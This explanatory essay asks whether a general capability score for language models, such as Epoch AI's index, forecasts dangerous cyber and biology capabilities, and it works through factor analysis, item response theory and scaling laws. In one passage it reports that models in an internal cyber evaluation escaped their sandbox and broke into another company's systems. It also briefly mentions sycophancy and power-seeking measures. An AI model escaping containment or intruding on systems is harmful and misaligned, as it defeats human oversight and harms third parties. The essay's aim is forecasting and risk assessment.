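# Whether a general capability score for language models predicts trends in specific dangerous capabilities

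## Benchmarks, common factors and dangerous capabilities

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text, which enables it to answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and usually report the share of tasks each model solves. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so statistical methods can condense much of the information in a table of results into one general score per model. A prominent example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI.

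Governments and developers worry most about a few abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a pathogen. These are harder to measure than academic knowledge or programming. Researchers disagree about whether a general capability score forecasts them, partly because they use "forecast" to mean different things.

### A table of scores

Benchmark results can be arranged in a table with a row for each model, a column for each benchmark, and the share of tasks solved in each cell. In practice, some cells are empty. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but could fill only 42% of the cells. Developers stop reporting an old benchmark once the best models score near its maximum, and the newer benchmarks did not exist when the older models came out.

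Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the analyst first standardises each column by subtracting its average from every score and dividing by its standard deviation. A standardised score of +1 means one standard deviation better than the average model. The correlation between two benchmarks is the product of each model's two standardised scores, averaged over all models. It ranges from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

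Krakauer compared eight benchmarks that had enough overlapping results and found that all 28 pairs correlated positively, from 0.42 to 0.96, with a mean of 0.82. He accepted pairs with as few as five models in common, so the individual correlations are rough.

The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported the same pattern in people in 1904. He compared preparatory school boys' standing in classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical ability and with a test of how small a difference in pitch they could hear. All six measures correlated positively with one another. The highest correlation was between classics and French, at 0.83. Perhaps surprisingly, the lowest was between musical ability and pitch discrimination, at 0.40. Musical ability correlated more strongly with classics, at 0.63.

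Spearman concluded that each test draws on one function common to all tests and on something specific to that test, in proportions that vary widely. He put the ratio of common to specific at 99 to 1 for classics and 49 to 51 for music. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, what the Latin pair had in common overlapped by only 74% with what the French pair had in common, and he attributed the rest to something specific to each language. Closely similar tests can therefore share more than the general factor. Cyber benchmarks resemble one another much as two Latin exercises do, so they may also measure a separate cyber ability.

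Positive correlations between test scores do not show that a single ability causes them. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, argued that they would also appear if each test drew on a large sample from a pool of many small, independent abilities, since any two such samples would overlap. Krakauer, like psychologists studying people, treats the common factor in language models' scores as a statistical regularity and the idea that a single capacity produces it as a hypothesis. A forecaster can use the regularity without knowing its cause while it holds, but the cause matters for guessing when it will stop holding.

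Language models are also an unusual population. Kearns (2025), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the set of models changes much faster than human abilities do. Developers also choose a model's size, which strongly affects scores on most tasks, so a factor that looks like ability may be a stand-in for size. Krakauer notes that release order alone raises the correlations, because later models are better than early ones at everything.

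### Two ways to reduce the table

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the weighted sum of standardised scores that varies most from model to model. With K benchmarks, a model's value on the first component is

G = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v_K z_K

where the z's are the model's standardised scores and the v's are weights whose squares add up to one. (Without that condition one could make the variance as large as one liked by using bigger weights.) The second component is the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variance while staying uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The variance that a component captures is its eigenvalue. Every standardised benchmark contributes a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to K, and the first component's share of the total is its eigenvalue divided by K.

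Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where the scores come from. In its simplest form, with one factor, a model's score on benchmark j is

zⱼ = lⱼ f + eⱼ

Here f is the general factor, which nobody observes directly. The loading lⱼ measures how strongly the score on benchmark j varies with f. The last term, eⱼ, is the part of the score specific to that benchmark. It includes random error and lasting quirks, such as an unusual answer format that some models handle poorly.

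The two methods treat that last term differently. Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, explain that factor analysis estimates common variance and unique variance separately, while PCA mixes them together in its components. Kearns makes the same point algebraically by showing that PCA, read as a model of common causes, is the factor equation with the error set to zero. Preacher and MacCallum recommend PCA for summarizing data compactly and factor analysis for explaining the correlations. Forecasting a dangerous capability doesn't fit either purpose neatly, because the forecaster may not care what the factor means, but only the common part of the scores can carry over to a test outside the table.

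For example, if each pair of three benchmarks correlates at 0.8, the first component weights all three equally by symmetry, and its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. The three eigenvalues add up to 3, so the first component explains 2.6/3, or 87%, of the variance.

Factor analysis gives a lower figure for the same table. Under a one-factor model, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. Each loading must therefore be the square root of 0.8, about 0.89, and the factor accounts for 80% of each benchmark's variance. The PCA figure is seven percentage points higher because the first component also includes some of the benchmarks' unique variance.

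Neither percentage measures forecast accuracy. Even with three uncorrelated benchmarks, the first component would account for 33% of the variance, and in a small table chance pushes the figure higher. (Parallel analysis, which compares the components with those from random data, helps guard against this.) The component is also calculated from the same benchmarks whose variance it explains. The best weighted sum of two of the benchmarks accounts for 71% of the variance in the third, with a typical error of a little over half a standard deviation. A test for a dangerous capability is usually not in the table, so 71% is the more relevant figure, but it assumes that the test has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the benchmarks used to predict it.

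A high percentage of explained variance can also hide real dimensions. Preacher and MacCallum rework a 1967 example in which an imaginary analyst measures 63 metal boxes in 11 ways. All 11 measurements follow from five basic ones: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. The analyst runs PCA, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, and gets three components that account for 90.7% of the variance, with density and cost per pound merged into one of them. Preacher and MacCallum blame the choice of method and the stopping rule, and think careful factor analysis can recover the structure. Similarly, if language models' cyber skill has so far risen in step with everything else, PCA will include it in the first component, and the share of variance explained will not show that cyber skill could later diverge from the rest.

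### What makes a capability dangerous

Developers and governments test for capabilities they consider dangerous because they could enable large-scale harm. The usual list includes cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, and automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. Automated research is included because it could lead to the other capabilities faster than anyone can test for them.

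In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carter Musheno argues that an impressive skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible route to harm. On this view, the danger depends on the user as well as the model. A model that can explain uranium enrichment does not supply centrifuges, so its explanation is more useful to a state with a nuclear industry than to a person with only a laptop.

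Benchmarks test a model without a user, while uplift trials measure how much a model helps the people using it. Researchers give some participants a model, give others only the tools they would have had anyway, and compare how well the groups do. In biology, the two kinds of evidence can diverge widely. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reported in 2025 that leading models had passed expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests, according to CSIS. In one uplift study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. (If one in ten managed it with the internet, that would mean about one in three with the model.) But a trial in which 153 participants did the laboratory work found no significant effect of AI on completing the several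 stages. A trial of that size could have missed a modest effect, but someone who read only the test scores would still have expected a good deal more than it found.

A declared risk threshold is a decision rule in which a developer or legislature states in advance which capabilities would trigger stricter duties for a model. Somebody then has to judge whether the evidence meets that description. For example, Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which Kearns cites, classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and names benchmarks among the tools for assessing them. The Act leaves technical experts to decide what counts as high impact. Benchmark scores and uplift trials can both be evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, but the same score could fall on either side depending on how the threshold is worded and how cautious the judge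 is.

### Why anyone wants to forecast from general scores

Testing every new model in every dangerous domain would be more direct than relying on a general score, but these tests are slower and more expensive than benchmarks. An uplift trial in biology needs recruits, supervisors and a laboratory, and the 153-person trial used models from mid-2025, which were about a year old by the time CSIS cited it. Most benchmarks are public, so anyone with access to a model can run them and check a developer's figures.

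Such tests also have to stay partly private, because publishing all the tasks and successful answers could serve as instructions. CSIS asks developers to disclose enough for an audit without publishing everything. Running the tests can also be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anyone running a serious cyber test now also has to pay for containment.

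Defenders need time to prepare. In 2023 the US health department issued a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. Screening is one of the few points at which someone could stop a digital design from becoming a physical pathogen. An update was due in August 2025, but CSIS describes it as still unfinished a year later. Over the same period, the UK institute found that the length of the cyber tasks that models complete on their own was doubling every few months. General scores are available within days or weeks of a model's release, and they would be useful if they gave even half a year's notice of such changes.

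### Ranking, level and pace

The claim that the general score predicts cyber capability can be true in one sense and false in another. Suppose four models are released in sequence with these invented scores. The last column continues the straight line through the first three models.

| Model | General score | Cyber score | Cyber score forecast from A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | |
| B | 110 | 12 | |
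| C | 120 | 14 | |
| D | 130 | 30 | 16 |

Here the general score ranks all the models correctly in the domain, and the correlation between the two columns is 0.88. That would be enough for a testing body deciding which of several models to examine first.

The general capability score does not predict the level that model D reaches, since the line gives 16 and the model scores 30. A developer deciding whether an unreleased model needs stronger safeguards has to get the level roughly right. Even a perfect ranking doesn't help if the predicted and actual scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

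The general score does not predict the pace of change in the cyber score here. The general score rises by ten points with each release, while the cyber score rises by two points, then two, then sixteen. Someone who had planned cyber defences around the general trend would have expected the third rise to be two points as well.

A correlation with the general score is a poor guide to how fast a capability is improving. Calculating it standardises each set of scores, which removes their average and spread, so a domain that climbs ten points a year and one that climbs forty can have the same correlation. Predicting the rate of progress in cyber requires a forecast of the general score and the number of cyber points that go with each general point. That ratio also has to stay stable as new models arrive. A table of models from a single moment cannot test whether it does, however strong the correlations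 are.

A forecast can also get the pace of progress right and the level wrong. If one company trains heavily on code and each of its models scores five points above the line, the forecast will be five points too low for every model but will still predict the company's rate of progress correctly.

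## How a general score is computed and used to forecast a capability

PCA works best on a nearly full table of scores, but tables of benchmark results are seldom that full. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fill about a fifth of the cells. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so models from 2020 and 2025 have seldom been tested on the same ones.

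Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating every benchmark's difficulty and every model's capability together. Epoch AI computes its index the same way, using 41 benchmarks according to its *Overview*.

### The curve between capability and score

The index rests on one formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as the ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units, and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should solve half its tasks. As C rises, the predicted score follows an S-shaped curve, flat near 0%, steep in the middle and flat again near 100%.

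The formula comes from item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who took different exams. That theory uses right and wrong answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used each model's overall score on a benchmark because many benchmarks don't come with results for each question. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two arbitrary halves would double its weight in the index.

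A benchmark's slope reflects how much its tasks differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can do one can do most of them, so scores rise sharply over a narrow range of capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21.

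The formula also runs backwards. If p is the score, then

C = D + ln(p/(1 − p)) / a

so one score on a benchmark of known difficulty and slope gives an estimate of the model's general capability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how to work out the precision of such an estimate: divide the benchmark's noise by the steepness of the curve at that point. With a slope of 0.1, one ECI point is worth 2.5 percentage points of score in the middle of the curve but less than half a percentage point where the model scores 95%. An error of five percentage points in the score therefore shifts the estimate by 2 ECI points in the first case and by more than 10 in the second. This is why a saturated benchmark says so little about which model is better.

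### Linking benchmarks from different years

Models tested on both an older and a newer benchmark allow the two to be placed on the same scale. Suppose three invented benchmarks all have a slope of 0.1, and the oldest has a difficulty of 100. Model P gets 73% on the oldest, which gives it a general score of 110. P gets only 27% on the middle benchmark, so that benchmark must have a difficulty of 120. A later model, Q, gets 73% on the middle benchmark and 27% on the newest, which gives Q a general score of 130 and the newest benchmark a difficulty of 140. A third model, R, is tested only on the newest benchmark and solves half of it, so its general score is 140. That is 30 points above P, even though P and R have no benchmark in common.

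In practice the slopes are unknown too, and the scores contain errors, so a chain is reliable only if many models were tested on both benchmarks in each link. The method also assumes that all the benchmarks measure the same ability. If the old benchmark tests reading and the new one tests mathematics, the thirty-point gap between P and R combines progress in both, and the fit cannot separate them.

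The fit compares predicted and observed scores only in the cells that have a score, so missing scores don't need to be filled in. A model with very few scores would get an unreliable estimate, so Ho and colleagues dropped models with three or fewer. Epoch AI also requires at least four.

Selective reporting can still bias the index. If a developer published only its model's favorable results, the fit would give the model too high a score. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running some benchmarks itself and by collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad.

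### Anchoring the scale

Scores alone don't determine the scale for capability and difficulty. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Halving every slope while doubling every capability and difficulty also changes nothing. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

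An ECI of 150 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Insofar as the formula holds, a gain of ten points adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on a given benchmark anywhere on the scale. In the paper by Ho and colleagues, the two anchor models scored 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit on the paper's scale corresponds to roughly 24 ECI points. They found that the most capable models were improving by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points.

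Because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks jointly, a model's score can shift slightly when new models or benchmarks are added. Anyone checking an old forecast should use the scores available at the time, because revised scores may include information from later models that the forecaster couldn't have had.

### From least squares to a Bayesian fit

The original procedure used least squares. It chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed scores, plus a small penalty for large parameter values. Without the penalty, lowering the estimated capability of a model that scored zero on everything would always improve the fit, so the estimate would have no lower limit.

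Least squares gives one best capability value for each model, so the uncertainty in that value needs a separate estimate. To set the error bars, Ho and colleagues shifted a model's capability until the total error of the fit had grown by 5%. The 5% threshold is a convention, so the error bars do not represent probabilities.

In November 2026, Epoch AI announced a Bayesian version of the score that uses the same formula. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the change was made to justify the uncertainty estimates better and to compare models directly. A Bayesian fit starts with a range of possible values for each unknown and uses the data to work out how plausible each combination of values is. Epoch AI starts with wide, flat ranges for capability and difficulty, and publishes the average of each model's resulting distribution with a 90% interval. Each draw from the fit contains a value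 for every model, which makes it possible to count how often one model scores higher than another.

Least squares gives a miss of five percentage points the same weight on every benchmark and everywhere on the curve. The new Bayesian fit estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark and assumes less noise near the ends of the curve, so a miss counts for more near the ends and for less on an erratic benchmark. For example, if the typical error is 10 percentage points where a model should score 50%, it is about 4 where the model should score 95%.

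Epoch AI tightened its rule for including a model at the same time. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% reveal little about its general capability.

The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no uncertainty by construction, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The intervals also depend on the assumption that one number describes each model. If cyber skill stopped tracking other capabilities, the fit could only treat the difference as noise in the cyber benchmarks, and the general index contains almost none of those.

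### Observational scaling laws

The ECI uses no information about how developers made the models. A method from 2024 includes training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model. Researchers had known for years that performance improves predictably with compute within a family of models that a developer trains in the same way at different sizes. But a family often has only three to five models, and a relation fitted to one family doesn't apply to another.

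Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into a few shared capabilities. They called those capabilities S, a short list of numbers for each model, and linked them to the data through three relations:

- Standard benchmark scores are weighted sums of the numbers in S.
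- Within a family, each number in S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.
- The log-odds of success on a harder target task are a weighted sum of the numbers in S, plus a constant.

To estimate S, they ran PCA on the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. Less than 1% of the scores were missing, and they filled those in with a version of PCA. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. All eight benchmarks have positive weights in the first component, from 0.08 for a test of truthfulness to 0.55 for school mathematics. The second component contrasts mathematics and programming with commonsense reasoning, and the third is mostly programming.

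In every model family shown, a straight line relating the first component to the logarithm of compute accounted for more than 90% of the variation. This is weaker evidence of a linear trend in families with very few models, because a line can easily pass close to three points. The slopes also differed widely between families. Ten times as much compute raised the first component by 0.52 in Llama-2 and by 0.13 in OPT, both families of openly available models from Meta. Forecasting the first component from compute therefore requires knowing the family, or at least how efficient the next training recipe will be.

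For the last relation, Ruan and colleagues fitted a logistic curve from the components to each target task, with weights chosen for that task. A forecast for a target that depends mainly on programming can therefore give extra weight to the programming component, whereas a forecast from the ECI uses only one number. Estimating the weights requires enough models with scores on the target.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it on weaker models and predicting the performance of stronger ones. They reported accurate predictions for tasks on which ability seems to appear suddenly, using only models weaker than the smallest Llama-2. They used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, which means carrying out multi-step tasks with tools. They also predicted how much models would gain from techniques such as reasoning step by step before answering.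 Ten to twenty well-chosen models were enough to reproduce the main findings.

These results come from the generation of models available in 2024, but they are still the clearest demonstration that ordinary benchmarks can predict performance on a harder kind of task. They demonstrate less than a forecast over time would, because the GPT-4 prediction used GPT-4's own scores on the simple benchmarks. Someone in 2022 who wanted to know what the best agent of 2023 could do would have had to forecast those scores as well. The analysis also identified programming as the driver of agent performance, which supports using more than one component.

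### Forecasting in two steps

To forecast a dangerous capability from a general score, forecasters predict the score and then use a curve that relates it to the capability. They can predict the score from a date or from a planned amount of compute.

A forecaster can predict next year's highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by extending the recent trend. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this kind of reasoning gained 6 points a year.

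The slope of such a trend can change without warning. Ho and colleagues checked what they would have forecast in September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date as a hard test because it was just before reasoning models arrived. When they estimated the date of a break in the trend from the data, they got April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after.

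A change in the pace of progress is difficult to detect as it happens. In simulations with moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But in simulations with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

A forecaster who knows how much compute the next training run will use can predict the score from compute instead of the date. In the three Llama families that Ho and colleagues used, ten times as much compute raised the score by about 0.39 units on average, or roughly 9 ECI points. The forecaster also has to allow for better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Ho and colleagues' central estimate was a sixfold reduction per year, but the three families gave estimates from no reduction to fiftyfold. That uncertainty makes compute a weak starting point unless the new model is trained in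 much the same way as an earlier one.

For the curve from the general score to the target, take an invented test of a dangerous capability with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 150. The best model today has a general score of 145, and the general trend is 15 points a year. The formula gives

today: 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1 × (145 − 150))) = 38%

in a year: 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1 × (160 − 150))) = 73%

An error in the general trend causes an error in the capability forecast. If the score rose by only 6 points, next year's model would reach 52%. Ho and colleagues give a confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units for the annual trend, or about 11 to 16 ECI points, which puts next year's model between 64% and 75%.

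The example assumes that the forecaster knows the test's difficulty and slope. This assumption is often the weakest part of the forecast for a new, hard test. Suppose the only models tested have general scores of 115 and 120. With the slope and difficulty above, they should score 3% and 5% on the test. With a slope of 0.2 and a difficulty of 135, they should score 2% and 5%. On a hundred tasks, the two versions differ by about one solved task, so the forecaster can't tell from the results which is right. But a model with a general score of 145 would score 38% under the first version and 88% under the second.

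Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them. Overestimating difficulty makes a forecast too reassuring. If no tested model has a dangerous capability yet, the general score can be used to forecast when models will be better in general, but it gives very little information about when they will pass a test of that capability.

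### The general part and the domain residual

Suppose that next year's model scores 160 overall but performs on the dangerous-domain test like a typical model that scores 169. Its true result is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.9)) = 87%, but the forecast from its general score was 73%.

One can write this as

domain capability = G + r

where G is the general score and r is the domain residual. In the example r is 9 points on the capability scale, or 14 percentage points of the test. The capability scale is the better one for comparing models, because the same 9 points can be worth 22 percentage points in the middle of the curve and under 3 near the top.

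Whether the residual ruins the forecast depends on when it arose:

| | General score | Residual | Score predicted from the general score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady lead, today | 145 | 9 | 38% | 60% |
| Steady lead, in a year | 160 | 9 | 73% | 87% |
| New lead, today | 145 | 0 | 38% | 38% |
| New lead, in a year | 160 | 9 | 73% | 87% |

In the steady case, a single test today would reveal the problem. The forecaster would measure 60% where the formula predicted 38%, correct by adding 9 points, and forecast next year's result accurately. In the other case, the formula fits today's model perfectly, so the forecaster has no reason to correct it.

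Over any period, the change in domain capability is the change in G plus the change in r. A forecast that uses only the general trend sets the change in r to zero. In the second case, the general score grew by 15 points and domain capability by 24, so domain capability grew 60% faster than forecast.

A high correlation does not rule this out. The correlation was 0.88 for models A to D despite the jump at the end, and a longer steady record before the jump raises it. If six models released a year apart have general scores of 85, 100, 115, 130, 145 and 160, and the residual is zero for the first five and 9 for the last, the correlation between general and domain capability is 0.996.

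A forecast can work even if the residual isn't constant. If the residual has always grown by 9 points for every 15 points of general progress, a curve fitted to past results will have a slope of 0.16 instead of 0.1, so the forecast will already include the extra growth. The forecast fails if that pattern changes. Checking whether the pattern is stable requires tracking the residual from one generation of models to the next, preferably with predictions fixed in advance.

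On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' formula accounted on average for 81% of the variation, although the same scores had been used to fit it. Its errors varied by developer. It predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several of Anthropic's Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

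Such differences could disturb a trend even if every company's residual stayed the same. If the leading general model comes from Google one year and from Anthropic the next, programming scores at the frontier will rise by more than the general score does. A forecaster who follows only the best model of each year would see programming progress speed up because the leading company changed. Ho and colleagues advise checking for separate abilities before using the general trend to forecast a single benchmark, and say that extending the benchmark's own trend may work better.

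Epoch AI also publishes domain scores for mathematics and software engineering. It calculates them by keeping the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimating each model's capability using only the benchmarks in that domain. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well in mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160. The 5-point difference is a domain residual.

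Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that the domain scores cannot show whether one field is progressing faster than another in the long run, so neither can a plot of these residuals over the years. This is because the general fit has already adjusted the benchmarks to the general trend. If mathematical skill had grown twice as fast as everything else, the fit would have given the mathematics benchmarks steeper slopes and placed their difficulties closer together, and the mathematics score would still have climbed at the general pace. The scores can still show sudden jumps, or one developer's models moving from below the trend to above it. The Cyber ECI goes through the same final step, after a separate fit that adds cyber benchmarks. To measure a lasting difference in pace, a researcher needs a scale for the domain that doesn't come from the general score, such as the length of the tasks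 that models can complete.

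## The case that one general score is enough

The simplest view is that domain residuals stay small enough to ignore. On this view, most differences between models on most tests are differences in general capability. A dangerous skill, like a benchmark, has a difficulty on the general scale, and models acquire the skill roughly when their general capability reaches that difficulty.

Models could gain dangerous skills at different times even if one general score predicts them all. For example, on the same scale as the general score, exploiting a certain kind of software flaw might have a difficulty of 140 and troubleshooting a laboratory protocol a difficulty of 155. If the highest general score keeps rising by 14 points a year, the trend that Epoch AI measured, models would gain the laboratory skill about 13 months after the cyber skill. A single general ability would produce that gap, so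 the gap isn't evidence of two separate abilities. Better evidence would be a model that had the harder skill but lacked the easier one, or cyber scores that began to climb faster than the general score implied.

### One factor across many tests

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used test results downloaded from Hugging Face in March 2024. The site listed 3,862 models, many of which were near-copies, so they removed duplicates and models with similar names, leaving 591. Looser filters that kept 1,599 or 2,415 models gave very similar results.

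The 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Every pair correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.73, whereas tests of human abilities typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

Some of that difference comes from better measurement. Models don't get tired, and half of the tests had 300 questions or more, so the scores contained little random error to weaken the correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the mean correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people.

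Nine of the 12 tests came from one benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that similar tests may have inflated the general factor. But similar content did not guarantee a high correlation. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two short tests that both drew on MMLU's elementary mathematics questions. The test closest to a dangerous domain combined computer security questions with questions on marketing and general facts.

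Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted the data poorly. Its score on the Tucker–Lewis index, a measure of fit, was 0.814, and the researchers wanted at least 0.95. They reached 0.977 with a bifactor model, in which every test depends on the general factor and the knowledge and reading tests also depend on a second, narrower one. They also had to let three pairs of tests share variation that the factors did not explain. The average loading was 0.81 on the general factor and 0.50 on the narrower one.

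A supporter of the one-score view can accept this result. Ilić and Gignac estimate that the general factor accounts for 94% of the variance in a total score across the 12 tests, so the total measures that factor very well. But this does not mean that the total predicts each test equally well.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found one factor, using newer and more varied benchmarks. They used results from the testing company Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. The loadings ranged from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test.

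Terminal-Bench, in which models carry out tasks through a computer's command line, loaded on the common factor at 0.834. This is probably the most relevant loading for cyber risk, because a cyberattack needs much the same kind of work. τ-bench, which tests agents that hold conversations and use tools, loaded at 0.818. The common factor therefore extends beyond exam questions, although none of the ten benchmarks measures a dangerous capability directly.

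Haznitrama and colleagues see the single factor as a weakness of current benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. They gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but the score on one component, a set of picture puzzles, correlated with that average at only 0.09. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from clearly negative to about 0.7, so the result is at most a hint that the puzzles measure a separate ability.

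### Tests of hazardous knowledge

A general factor in ordinary benchmarks helps forecast dangerous capabilities only if they correlate with it too. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) provide some direct evidence in *Safetywashing*, although they were studying a different question. They suspected that many AI safety benchmarks really measured general capability, which would let a developer pass off a more capable model as a safer one.

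They tested 24 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 22 chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. They first built a general score from 14 ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA and tests of mathematics and commonsense reasoning:

- They calculated the correlation between every pair of benchmarks, using the models' ranks instead of their raw scores to limit the influence of outliers.
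- They took the first principal component of that table of correlations and used its weights to combine each model's standardised scores.

The first component accounted for 72% of the variance in ranks among base models and 71% among chat models. The resulting score correlated at 0.96 with the logarithm of training compute in both groups.

Ren and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between this general score and each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. Among chat models, the correlation was 0.80 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and 0.83 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Correlations were weaker for three tests of social bias, from 0.18 to 0.40. Sycophancy, the tendency to give the answer a user seems to want, got worse as general capability rose, with a correlation of −0.73.

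The test of hazardous knowledge was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The table shows the WMDP results alongside those from three tests of cyber skill or willingness to help with cybercrime.

| Test | What it measures | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | Hazardous knowledge | −0.91 | −0.87 |
| WMDP chemistry | Hazardous knowledge | −0.88 | −0.86 |
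| WMDP cyber | Hazardous knowledge | −0.86 | −0.87 |
| CyberSecEval 2, exploit | Skill at exploiting software flaws | −0.31 | −0.49 |
| CyberSecEval 2, MITRE | Refusal to help with cyberattacks | −0.25 | 0.55 |
| HarmBench, cybercrime | Refusal of cybercrime requests | −0.50 | −0.07 |

The correlations for WMDP are negative because a correct answer counts as unsafe. Researchers use the benchmark to check whether a developer has removed hazardous knowledge from a model. The −0.91 for biology means that base models with higher general scores tended to answer more of the hazardous questions correctly. If WMDP were scored as an ordinary knowledge test, that correlation would be +0.91.

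This correlation is about as strong as it could reasonably be. If the first component accounts for 71% of the variance, the benchmarks in the general score correlate with it at about 0.84 on average, the square root of 0.71. WMDP correlates with the score just as strongly even though it is not one of those benchmarks, perhaps partly because it resembles several of them. The general score already included graduate-level biology and chemistry questions from GPQA and medical questions from another test, many of them multiple-choice, like WMDP's.

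The correlation with skill at exploiting software flaws was much weaker. Many of the models were small, and a test that most of them fail can't rank them reliably, so the exploit figures may understate the connection. Still, these data give little support for assuming that practical cyber skill follows the general score as closely as cyber knowledge does.

Chat training changed willingness to help much more than it changed knowledge. On the MITRE test, the correlation with general capability went from −0.25 to 0.55, so more capable chat models tended to refuse more often. On WMDP's cyber questions, the correlation barely changed. A single score is therefore much more plausible as a predictor of what models can do than of what they agree to do, which developers can change separately.

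Another of the paper's results changes sign between versions. In the conference version, measures of power-seeking and unethical conduct in text-based games have correlations of 0.46 to 0.55, meaning that more capable models behave better. In a later version, Ren and colleagues give −0.46 to −0.53 for the same kinds of measure. Because the sizes are so similar, the difference probably comes from a reversed scale rather than a change in the models' behaviour. The WMDP result is less doubtful, since one would expect more capable models to answer more questions correctly.

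These findings come from models such as Llama-3 and Qwen1.5, which predate the first reasoning models. The later version used 27 base and 26 chat models, and its general component accounted for 78.3% and 70.8% of the variance, respectively. The single factor also held up in the 2026 analysis of 156 models. But high scores on hazardous-knowledge tests have been a poor guide to practical help. In the trial where 153 people did laboratory work, AI had no significant effect. Even if the general score predicts WMDP results well, those results are only one step towards predicting uplift.

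### Why many skills could rise together

The causal argument for one score starts with the training data, which includes computer code, biology papers, legal arguments and arithmetic from the Internet. A model that gets better at predicting all of this text has to get better at many of the skills people used to write it. Kearns traces this idea through early research on language models, in which training larger models on Internet text seemed to improve summarisation, inference and several other tasks at once, without a separate system for each.

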